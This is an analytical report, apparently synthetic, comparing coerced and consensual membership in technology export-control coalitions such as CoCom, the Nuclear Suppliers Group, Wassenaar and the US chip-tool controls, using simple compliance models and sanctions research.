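# Coercion and Consent in Building International Technology Control Coalitions

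## Technology control coalitions and how states are brought into them

A technology control coalition is a group of states that agree to restrict the export or use of a technology. Governments have built such coalitions around nuclear material, missiles, computers and, most recently, the machines that make advanced chips. The best-known Cold War example is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies withheld militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Usually one or two states strongly want the controls and have to get the others to agree through threats, rewards or persuasion. Anyone who hopes to build a new coalition, including one to govern the most capable AI models, therefore needs to know whether states that joined under threat keep the rules as well as states that joined willingly.

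A state threatened into joining a technology control coalition has a reason to comply for as long as the threat holds, but it also has a grievance. Consent avoids that grievance, though a state may have consented only because the rules required so little of it.

### Licences, lists and the problem of the other seller

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer. Most trade doesn't need one, and governments require it mainly for goods on a control list, which describes items in enough technical detail to separate a controlled machine from an ordinary one. Many entries are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine that can shape propellers for ferries or submarines. CoCom's lists covered computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of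 CoCom with the present US controls on China.

Officials can also require a licence because of who will use an item or what it will be used for. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by a Washington think tank, describes end-user controls, which apply to named companies and institutions, and end-use controls, which can cover almost any product if it might help to make a weapon of mass destruction. Officials may approve nearly every licence application or refuse nearly every one, so two governments with identical control lists can permit very different amounts of trade.

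The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), defined export controls in 1958 as a way to weaken another country's military by enough to justify their cost to the country imposing them. Each coalition member makes this judgment separately, and a state that feels less threatened, or sells more to the target, can reasonably reach a different conclusion.

Whether an export control is worth imposing also depends on what other sellers do. Suppose firms in countries A, B and C make a machine that a rival state needs, and the rival buys ten a year from each. If A stops its firm from selling, and the firms in B and C can each build five more, the rival still gets thirty machines and A has given up ten sales without reducing the rival's supply. If B then joins A, the firm in C has no competitors and can probably raise its price, but the rival can still buy machines.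 Supply stops only when C joins too. Each new member makes it more profitable for C to stay out, so the last holdout is the state whose agreement matters most and the one that gives up most by agreeing.

In real markets, a partial refusal can at least delay the buyer, because new production lines take years and C's machine may be worse than A's. Some products also have only one maker. CSIS notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. For those machines, the Dutch government's decision matters far more than anyone else's. But the three-seller problem is the usual one, and officials have long known it. The CIA economist James Noren, in a passage cited by The Foreign Service Journal, wrote that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about controls on the Soviet Union, partly because Washington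 so often failed to bring other countries in. In December 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said she had to make sure that China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

One partial remedy is for sellers to tell each other which buyers they have refused. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear goods, are supposed to report the sales they refuse and not to make sales that other members have refused, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains. This helps once sellers have joined, but it does nothing to get them to join.

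### Coercion, inducement and consent

Coercion means winning a state's agreement by threatening or imposing a penalty if it refuses. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office in charge of these controls, warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It said the consequences it might consider included import restrictions and new licence requirements on advanced chips. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, works the same way. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, describes it as a choice for allies between tightening their own controls on China and facing US restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. The Dutch trade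 minister responded that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

Inducement means winning a state's agreement by offering it something it would not otherwise get. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty offers them cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy in return.

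A state consents when it agrees because it finds the terms, including any inducements, acceptable without a threat. A state that joins in return for inducements can therefore be consenting, and so can a reluctant one, as long as it would have signed had nobody threatened it.

A state faces a threat if refusing would leave it worse off than if nobody had approached it, and an offer if refusing would leave it in the same position. The main instrument of American pressure makes this test hard to apply.

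### How US law reaches goods made abroad

A government's export controls normally cover what leaves its own territory. Extraterritorial controls apply a national rule to foreign firms selling foreign-made goods from abroad. The United States relies on two such rules, one based on what a product contains and the other on how the firm made it.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product can fall under US control because of the controlled US parts it contains. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as of April 2026, the rule applies for most destinations when those parts make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. For a few heavily sanctioned states, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 per cent. A foreign machine worth $10 million with $2 million of controlled American parts would therefore fall under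 the rule if it were going to Iran, but not if it were going to China. For some goods the threshold is zero. For example, a single US-origin chip of a listed type brings certain advanced chipmaking tools under US control when they are bound for China, unless an exemption applies.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how an item was made, so it can cover a machine with no American parts. It is a family of rules, each with two conditions. First, the maker must have produced the item directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Second, the item must be going to a destination, buyer or use that the rule names. An item that meets both conditions falls under US regulations, and the exporter must then check whether the sale needs a licence.

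In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to listed chipmaking tools that contain a component from a plant using US-derived equipment. For example, a South Korean toolmaker might use no American parts or software but buy a small controller chip from a factory in Taiwan that runs equipment designed with US technology. If its machine is of a listed type, the firm may need US permission to sell it to a customer in China. The bureau found US tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to treat the presence of even one integrated circuit as a warning sign. CSIS concludes that the rule in effect treats every chip in the world as American.

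Few South Korean firms can ignore all this, because most need the United States. The threat behind both rules is that Washington can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from US-controlled goods unless it gets a licence. This threat also gives foreign firms a reason to remove American parts and tools from their supply chains, which would slowly weaken it, though the December 2024 wording makes it much harder to escape the rules this way.

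### When the reward is relief from a penalty

The December 2024 rule exempted listed tools exported from 33 countries or from any other country that had "implemented equivalent controls". The exemption applied only if the exporter did not have its headquarters or parent company in China or another state under a US arms embargo. The 33 countries, which the bureau named in *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (2024), include Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

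For a government not on the exemption list, the rule is both a threat and a reward. If the government adopts matching rules, its firms deal with their own licensing office instead of an American one. If it declines, they need Washington's permission to sell machines they built at home. The exemption is an offer when compared with the situation after the rule took effect, but part of a threat when compared with the situation before. The earlier baseline is better because the same government created both the penalty and the relief from it. Under the later baseline, any threat would count as an offer once the threatening state had imposed the penalty.

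Even so, one rule can coerce some states and not others. Japan had put advanced lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment on its own control list in July 2023, as a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations records, so the December 2024 exemption asked nothing new of it on those items. (Tokyo may have acted earlier because it expected pressure of this kind. A threat that a government anticipates leaves little trace on paper, which is a recurring difficulty with this evidence.)

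The American controls on exports to Russia and Belarus also use this kind of exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes 38 countries and territories from certain licence requirements because they committed to "substantially similar" controls. Thirty-two of the entries date from 3 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and South Korea's followed on 10 March. Most of those governments were already preparing to punish Russia. For them, the exemption looks much more like a way to avoid double licensing than like coercion, although its legal design is close to that of the chip-tool exemption. Judging whether a state was coerced therefore requires knowing what it would have done without the rule, as well as what the rule says.

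### Compliance, depth and durability

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches the rules it accepted. On its own, it is a weak measure of success, because a government whose firms have never built a lithography machine can keep a promise not to export one without changing anything. A better measure also has to account for depth, which is how far an agreement makes a member depart from what it would have done anyway. Nobody can observe depth directly, but clues include the sales a country gives up and the policy it followed before it joined.

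A state can also comply with a rule that doesn't constrain it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, maintains a common control list, but each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale, so a member can approve every sale without breaking a rule.

Durable compliance means keeping to the rules after the original threat or reward has weakened. It is the measure most relevant to the opening question and the hardest to find evidence for, since compliance under a standing threat shows only that the threat works. Better evidence comes when the threatening state loses interest or leverage, or when the promised benefit stops arriving. CSIS argues that allies' failure to match US controls reflects their willingness to act and capacity to enforce as well as gaps in their legal powers. A reluctant government can keep a rule in law but assign very few people to enforce it.

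### Supplier coalitions and restraint agreements

In a supplier coalition, states that sell a technology agree to deny it to others outside the group while continuing to make and use it themselves. The targets have not agreed to the controls and will look for ways to evade them. In a restraint agreement, the members limit what they themselves build or acquire, so each member both enforces the limits and is subject to them.

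Supplier coalitions and restraint agreements differ in what members give up and what they risk if another member cheats. A supplier that keeps its word loses customers, and cheating sends those customers to a competitor. A state that restrains itself gives up a capability, perhaps a weapon, and may be in danger if another member cheats. A supplier coalition can verify compliance largely from licence records and customs data, whereas members of a restraint agreement need some knowledge of what happens inside each other's laboratories and plants. Lessons about pressure from one kind may not carry over to the other, because a threat to a state's exports may be enough to make it forgo a sale but far too weak to make it forgo a weapon.

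Five of the six coalitions compared below are supplier coalitions. Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty is chiefly a restraint agreement, and it restrains its members unequally, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate on disarmament. An agreement to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would also be a restraint agreement.

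| Coalition | Dates | Members | Target | Legal form | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | United States, most NATO allies, Japan | Soviet bloc, and China through a related body | Informal agreement | Unanimity |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force since 1970 | About 190 states | Spread of nuclear weapons to any further state | Treaty | Amendments need a majority of parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and all parties on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
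| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | 48 governments | Nuclear weapons programmes; no named state | Voluntary guidelines | Consensus |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | 35 states | Missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction; no named state | Voluntary guidelines | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 states | Destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and dual-use goods; no named state | Political commitment, with licensing left to each member | Consensus |
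| Chip-tool alignment | Since 2023 | United States, Japan, Netherlands | China in practice; Dutch and Japanese lists cover all destinations | Separate national rules, no published agreement | None in common |

Under a consensus rule, any one member can block a change. The rule also covers admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where all existing members must agree to invite a newcomer, which must accept the guidelines in full, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Consensus protects members from obligations they never accepted, but it makes the group slow. Adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, according to CSIS. Wassenaar would also be hard to use against a named rival, since it describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states". The chip-tool alignment has no common body, so each government can change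 its own rules quickly but must find another way to make its partners follow.

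## The case for pressure

Advocates of pressure argue that the last seller outside a supplier coalition gains the most by staying out, and that a seller inside it can earn much the same profit by secretly breaking its promises. Because no higher authority enforces promises between governments, they argue, a coalition lasts only if some member, usually the strongest, is able and willing to impose penalties that outweigh the profits from cheating. Governments that intend to comply need these penalties too. An official who wants to refuse a sale can more easily justify the refusal to the exporter and to colleagues in the trade ministry if approving the sale would clearly hurt the country more. Each member can also restrain its own firms with more confidence if it knows that foreign competitors will be punished for taking their customers.

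### What it takes to stop a sale

Suppose a government in a supplier coalition must decide whether to let a firm make a forbidden sale. The sale earns g now. It also damages the coalition, because other members relax their own controls in response, and this costs the government v in every later period. Governments care less about distant losses than near ones, so a loss one period away counts for only a fraction d of its full value, a loss two periods away for d², and so on. Added up without end, these losses come to dv/(1 − d). Finally, an enforcing state may punish the sale. It does so with probability q, and the penalty costs the seller p. The government complies if

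g < qp + dv/(1 − d)

Suppose a sale is worth 10, the seller loses 1 in each later period, and d is 0.9. The later losses add up to 9, so a government that faces no penalty will sell. An even chance of a penalty of 4 raises the expected loss by 2, to 11, so the government complies. The penalty can be much smaller than the gain because the damage to cooperation already provides most of the deterrent.

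If the sale is worth 20 and v stays the same, the expected penalty must exceed 11. With an even chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed 22, compared with 2 for the smaller sale. Doubling the value of the sale therefore makes the required penalty eleven times as large. A government is in roughly this position when a coalition extends its controls from a few machines that a firm rarely ships to the firm's best-selling product.

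The enforcer can make punishment harsher or more likely. Making it more likely may be harder, since a government can cheat without announcing it. *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* (1995), a review of two books on sanctions coalitions, points out that an unhappy member of CoCom could relax its enforcement without leaving the group.

By the same formula, some coalitions need no enforcer. If d is 0.95, the later losses total 19, and the government refuses the sale worth 10 even if it would face no penalty for selling. Walentek (2019), in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, reaches a similar result for two states deciding whether to impose sanctions together. Imposing sanctions costs a state c and gives the other state a benefit b. If each copies what the other did last time, both do best to keep cooperating as long as the probability of another round is at least c/b. With a cost of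 3 and a benefit of 5, a 60 per cent chance of another round is enough.

A bigger temptation also doesn't always require a much bigger penalty. If v doubles along with g, the later losses in the example come to 18, so any expected penalty above 2 will deter the sale worth 20. The case for heavy penalties therefore depends on temptation growing faster than the value of cooperation as members' obligations increase.

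### Easy music and good compliance

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that temptation does grow faster. They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states generally keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars blamed most lapses on vague rules or weak administration and thought punishment did little good.

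Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She goes to concerts and hears very few mistakes, although the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties require little or, in the terms used earlier, lack depth.

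To show how a treaty's depth affects the punishment it needs, Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and consider equal cuts. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. With d at 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side threatens two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat never to cooperate again can't support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figure depends on the payoffs they chose. The more general reason for a ceiling is that, in their model, the profit from cheating rises quickly as the treaty gets deeper, while the benefit of the treaty rises slowly.

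The only punishment in this model is the withdrawal of cooperation, so the model has a v but no separate p. A treaty above the ceiling would need another penalty, such as a threat to some other part of the relationship. Downs and colleagues thought the most effective penalties probably come from individual states acting separately. Their argument therefore supports enforcement, but supports a single dominant enforcer only indirectly.

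They then looked for deep agreements that had survived without punishment and found few. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals for which the Montreal Protocol is famous came before states ratified it. Trade rules did become much stricter over time, but so did their enforcement. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it, automatically authorises retaliation unless the offender complies or pays compensation, or every member objects.

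Oil tankers provide better evidence, because the industry and the problem stayed the same while the rules changed. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Easier inspection must explain some of the improvement, since an official can see a missing tank much more readily than a discharge in mid-ocean. In the supplier example, q and p both went up. The tanker rules also resemble export controls in that the penalty fell on companies, which are less able than governments to be defiant.

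Downs and colleagues acknowledged awkward cases in the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which were deep but had no provisions for enforcement. One eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. They replied that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it also makes the treaties hard to use as evidence for either side. They also conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, although officials don't know how to bring about such changes deliberately.

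The larger difficulty is that strongly enforced agreements are also rare. Downs and colleagues said they therefore could not test directly whether depth and enforcement rise together. Their argument means that the managerial school can no longer rely on its best statistic, and that anyone who cites a coalition's clean record has to show that its rules required members to give something up. It does not show how many deep agreements governments would have signed if a strong enforcer had been available.

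### Making the threat believable

Punishing a partner also hurts the enforcing state by reducing its trade and straining the alliance. A government that expects the enforcer to back down can treat the probability of punishment, p, as zero, however large the announced penalty.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, the political scientist Lisa Martin (1992) studied how leading states overcome this doubt. In most sanctions campaigns one state leads, and the others would prefer to keep trading while it bears the cost. Martin argued that sanctions by several states often involve coercion at two stages, as the leader first presses its partners and the coalition then presses the target. The leader can threaten its partners or offer them side payments, which are rewards on unrelated matters, but either works only if the partners believe it will follow through. She concluded that this belief depends mainly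 on whether an international institution is involved and whether the leader is willing to bear heavy costs itself.

In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, Martin (1993) explained the role of costs through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home and abroad for going back on a public commitment. A president who has already banned profitable exports will look foolish if the campaign collapses, so partners have reason to take the president's threats and promises seriously. A government that asks its allies to give up sales while its own firms keep selling lacks this advantage.

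Martin's data covered 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. Cooperation was high when the measures were costly and when international organisations were involved. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, noted that such a correlation doesn't establish a cause, which is why Martin added case studies. One examined the European Community's sanctions on Argentina after the 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands. Community membership linked the sanctions to a separate dispute over budget contributions, which gave Britain and its partners something to trade. Outside the Community, Britain received significant support only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, and the American help came later. The budget link could support threats, but it also allowed mutually beneficial exchanges, so part of what Martin calls coercive cooperation would count as inducement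 in this report.

The link between costs and cooperation may have another explanation. A leading state accepts heavy costs when it thinks the stakes are high, and its allies may have joined because they thought so too. Martin warned that the statistical ranges around her predicted numbers of cooperating countries were wide enough to include just one. She also warned that the data leave out every occasion on which nobody took the lead and no sanctions followed.

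Her results give less support to the idea of a dominant enforcer than her book's title suggests. According to *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions*, they imply that dominant powers attract less cooperation for their sanctions than smaller leading states do. The review doesn't think this refutes theories that stress dominance, because other research found that sanctions led by dominant powers succeed more often. But sanctions that succeed with little cooperation are little guide to holding a coalition together, and a supplier coalition usually needs its members' cooperation.

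Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, gives advocates of pressure firmer support on enforcement. He asked why sanctions with broad international backing had not worked better than sanctions by one state. His tests suggested that the problem was enforcement. Governments agreed to join and later backslid, and the target, expecting this, waited for the coalition to weaken. In his 110 cases, about 55 per cent of sanctions campaigns drew no cooperation and only 9 per cent drew a significant amount. Later research on a larger set of cases, described by Walentek, found sanctions by several states more effective on average than sanctions by one. Drezner's puzzle may therefore partly reflect the data available to him, though backsliding remains a problem.

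Drezner's remedy gives less support to the case for pressure. He found that coalitions held together much better when they were run through an international organisation, but he credited reassurance given in advance, along with side payments and help in resisting domestic lobbies, rather than punishment of defectors afterwards.

A leading state can also compensate its partners. In simulations reported in *The value of coalitions*, published in Economic Policy, the coalition's losses from sanctions on Iran and Russia fell disproportionately on small states close to the target. To spread the losses evenly, members would have to transfer $2.9 billion among themselves in the Iranian case and $4.9 billion in the Russian one, with the United States paying the most. China is the most valuable holdout. If it joined, Iran's losses would rise by nearly 75 per cent and Russia's by about 22 per cent.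 But China is also among the states that the United States would find hardest to punish for staying out, so the case for pressure is weakest there.

### Charging outsiders

An enforcer can also penalise states that never joined. The economist William Nordhaus modelled this in 2015 for climate policy, where every country benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it makes its own. Members of his "climate club" agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He found that without the tariff, only coalitions that cut emissions very little hold together. With a small tariff, a large coalition making substantial cuts becomes stable, because most countries would rather pay for the cuts than lose trade with the members.

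The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs of their own. It also uses a penalty that members have little reason to waive, since a small tariff can benefit the countries that charge it. An export-control coalition has no equivalent penalty. If it punishes an outsider by refusing to sell to it, its own firms lose the business.

Such a club also has to reach a certain size before it works. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) showed that linking trade to a shared good such as a stable climate produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose joining costs a country 6, and each member's tariff costs an outsider 1. A country will stay out if the club has four members but join if it has eight. Under the same rules, a tiny club and a nearly universal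 one can both be stable, so someone has to recruit the first members by means other than the tariff.

The American chip-tool exemption, which spares countries with equivalent controls from US licensing, works on a similar principle. But the US penalty can be effective before many other countries join, because so much of the chip industry already depends on American technology.

### Control of the hubs

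The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have given the best-known account of this kind of power. Much of the world's finance and advanced manufacturing runs through a few hubs, such as payment networks and the makers of chip-design software. A government with legal authority over a hub can see who is dealing with whom and shut a company out. Farrell and Newman call the use of this position "weaponised interdependence" and the points where a state can cut others off "chokepoints". *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes their comparison of Washington to "a spider at the heart of a global web".

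For the supplier in the earlier example, American access to information raises q, the chance of punishment, and American control of the chokepoint raises p. Washington can use both against a rival or against a partner that keeps supplying it. The American rules on foreign-made chip tools already rely on this leverage, and the MATCH Act would use it further.

Having this leverage makes a government more likely to use it. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery, two political scientists who studied sanctions begun between 1947 and 2000, found that sanctions became more likely as the potential sanctioner's economy grew or as it became more central in the network of trade agreements. But Drezner cautions that few countries can do serious harm on their own by cutting off trade, and that none keeps this ability for long. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, Kline and Hwang's (2021) annotated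 guide to the research, cites a study of 174 sanctions cases from the First World War to 2000 in which 34 per cent were at least partly successful. That figure leaves out threats that worked without being carried out, so it probably understates what leverage can do. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that a dominant state is tempted to push its controls further than the chokepoint requires, which makes its partners reluctant to enforce them.

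Success rates for sanctions are an imperfect guide to export controls. The historian Tor Egil Førland, whose work Kline and Hwang summarise, argued that CoCom was never a sanctions regime in the usual sense. Sanctions are meant to change the target's policy, whereas CoCom was meant to slow down the Soviet military, which required no Soviet concession. A technology control coalition needs its own members and their companies to keep refusing sales.

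The American sanctions on Iran show that pressure can help deny a country foreign investment without changing its foreign policy. In 1996 Congress passed the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, which penalised foreign companies that invested in Iran's energy industry. The European Union and Japan protested. In 2000 Drezner judged that the act had still helped to keep any appreciable amount of foreign capital out of Iran, but that Iran had not changed its foreign policy.

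## The case for consent

Advocates of consent argue that governments generally keep promises they made willingly, and that when they fail to, the cause is usually something a penalty can't fix. A leading state should therefore look for terms its partners can accept and then help them carry those terms out. They add that threats make partners enforce controls grudgingly and give foreign companies a reason to escape the threatening state's reach.

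### Why governments keep their agreements

The managerial school, which Downs and colleagues accused of relying on easy treaties, took its main ideas from Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. *On Compliance* (1993) explained why governments tend to comply with treaties, and their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995) developed the argument.

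Part of their explanation is bureaucratic. Officials don't have time to reconsider every treaty whenever a temptation comes along, so they follow the rule unless a colleague makes a strong case for breaking it. Governments also don't have to sign treaties that harm their interests, and years of negotiation give them time to fit the text to those interests or to change their minds about what the interests are. Finally, Chayes and Chayes thought that legal obligation matters in itself. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty against it, the United States would have made some limited military response. Building one in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged the whole relationship. (This example also fits the supplier formula, since a breach that angers everyone raises v, the later cost of cheating.)

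Chayes and Chayes admitted that the general tendency to comply was an untestable assumption. They asked how a researcher would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopted the assumption because it directs attention to what officials can improve. They thought sanctions cost too much and were too hard to organise to use regularly.

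They traced most apparent breaches to unclear rules, weak capacity and delay. The missile treaty required certain radars to be on the "periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which the wording arguably allowed. A treaty on air pollution binds governments, but power stations and drivers do the polluting, so a government needs laws, inspectors and money before it can comply. Even a willing government may need years to make the changes it has promised.

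Export controls resemble the pollution treaty because governments make the promises and companies ship the goods. A panel of experts found similar problems in CoCom, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). Member governments interpreted the same technical limits differently. When a limit was unclear, American firms tended to refuse the order or ask for permission, while foreign firms were more likely to ship, especially where governments had spent little on enforcement. Some smaller members had so few technical experts that they relied on advisers from industry. The panel wanted CoCom to review its list more often than every four years and to keep a file of past decisions, and it noted a proposal for more technical staff. A penalty would not have made the limits clearer, although it might have persuaded some governments to hire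 more inspectors.

### Can consent support deep commitments?

Chayes and Chayes had already partly conceded the point that Downs and colleagues later made about easy treaties. They wrote that governments may refuse strict rules and settle for looser ones if they doubt that others will comply. But they thought a loose agreement could be the start of a more serious one. The ozone treaties developed this way, from a general convention in 1985 to a protocol in 1987 and amendments in 1990, though Downs and colleagues noted that most of the cuts preceded ratification.

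The missile treaty is a harder test, because it restricted weapons that both sides wanted. In the 1980s the Reagan administration was determined to develop a missile defence system in space. Congress insisted that the tests comply with the traditional reading of the treaty, and the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each one. The treaty therefore limited the programme even though no outside body could enforce it. But the unit's rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. They treated the radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, as the one Soviet breach that was hard to dispute.

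Consent seems able to support a deep commitment when someone powerful in the country wants to keep it, as Congress did. The practical task is to choose controls that most members value enough to keep without the threat of a penalty.

### How a leading state earns cooperation

In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Mastanduno studied how the United States secured its allies' cooperation in CoCom. He argued that a leading state earns cooperation by keeping the control list short, obeying the rules it wants others to obey, and sharing the costs. If the list is short, allies can see a military reason for each item. When the leader follows the rules and shares the costs, allies have less reason to suspect that the controls are there to benefit its exporters.

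CoCom's record partly supports this. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its control list was narrow and Washington generally deferred to its allies. During the détente of the 1970s, Washington sought more exceptions for American exporters and other members did the same for theirs, until there were thousands of requests each year.

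Even a leader that follows the rules can look selfish. The National Academies panel noted that the United States submitted most of the requests for exceptions. Americans took this to mean that they obeyed the rules more strictly than others, while many people abroad thought American firms were trying to get into the market first. The panel looked for evidence of unfair advantage and found none.

Martin found that allies cooperate more when the leader bears heavy costs. This fits Mastanduno's theory as well as her own, because the costs may make the leader's requests seem fair rather than make the leader more credible. Her data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

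The 1980s fit this argument less well. The United States pressed its allies hard and added items to the list, yet by 1987 the panel thought CoCom was more reliable than it had been a few years earlier. The panel attributed this to a widespread belief among the allies that Soviet purchases of Western technology were a military threat. Good leadership may therefore matter less when allies already agree about the danger.

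### Why control lists grow

The Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that any government can keep the yard small for long.

Civilian industry supports military power, so officials can nearly always find a military reason to control one more product. In the 1970s the US Defense Department began to focus on controlling the knowledge needed to make products instead of the products themselves. The Bucy Report, an influential 1976 report for the department, favoured controls on widely used computers because they would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. Officials can apply the same reasoning to China today because its policy is to join its civilian and military industries.

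Governments also use export controls to punish conduct that has little to do with the technology. Presidents Carter and Reagan tightened them over the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. In 2023 Washington put six Chinese aerospace firms on the Entity List after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. And politicians can easily attack an official for controlling too little. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."

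Expanding a control list drives partners away because the most clearly military items usually go on it first. Later additions tend to have larger civilian markets and weaker military justifications, so members give up more sales for controls they value less. Licensing offices must also judge more applications with the same staff. Officials in Europe and Asia told the National Academies panel that CoCom's list had grown beyond what CoCom could enforce.

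CoCom's unanimity rule made this worse because it applied to removing items from the list as well as adding them. One government could keep a control in place after the others had stopped believing in it, and the panel warned that the others might then claim to support it but enforce it loosely. The panel recommended requiring unanimity only for additions.

Control lists do sometimes shrink. CoCom removed lower-level computers from its list in the 1980s after a ten-year argument. Lind and Mastanduno have identified a strong tendency for lists to grow, but a government that reviews its list regularly can resist it.

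### How pressure uses up its own leverage

Enforcing extraterritorial controls requires help from the governments that resent them. The National Academies panel found that foreign-owned firms in CoCom countries often ignored the requirement to get American permission before re-exporting goods. It also doubted that Washington could stop a sale abroad if the local government wasn't trying to. In the supplier formula, a resentful partner lowers q, the chance of punishment.

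The penalty can also shrink, because foreign firms can stop buying American parts. Commercial satellites are the best-documented case. In 1999, after a congressional inquiry found that American manufacturers had given China missile design information without a licence, the United States returned these satellites to its strict arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The rules also covered American components in foreign satellites. The French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" spacecraft, and its market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review. Some American companies said the European Space Agency had told European firms to find non-American suppliers.

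Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005. The figures are averages for 1996–98 and 2002–05 from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The same study contains two other measures, both based on the number of satellites launched.

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | After the change |
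|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 41% (2002–05) |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% (2002–06) |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% (2002–06) |

In the late 1990s, American manufacturers built most of the satellites for several large networks in low orbit, such as Iridium. When those orders ended, the American share was likely to fall regardless of the export rules. The American share of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, is a better guide to competitiveness, and it fell by 10 percentage points instead of 22. More than half of that fall came in 1999–2001, when some of the satellites launched had received their licences under the old rules.

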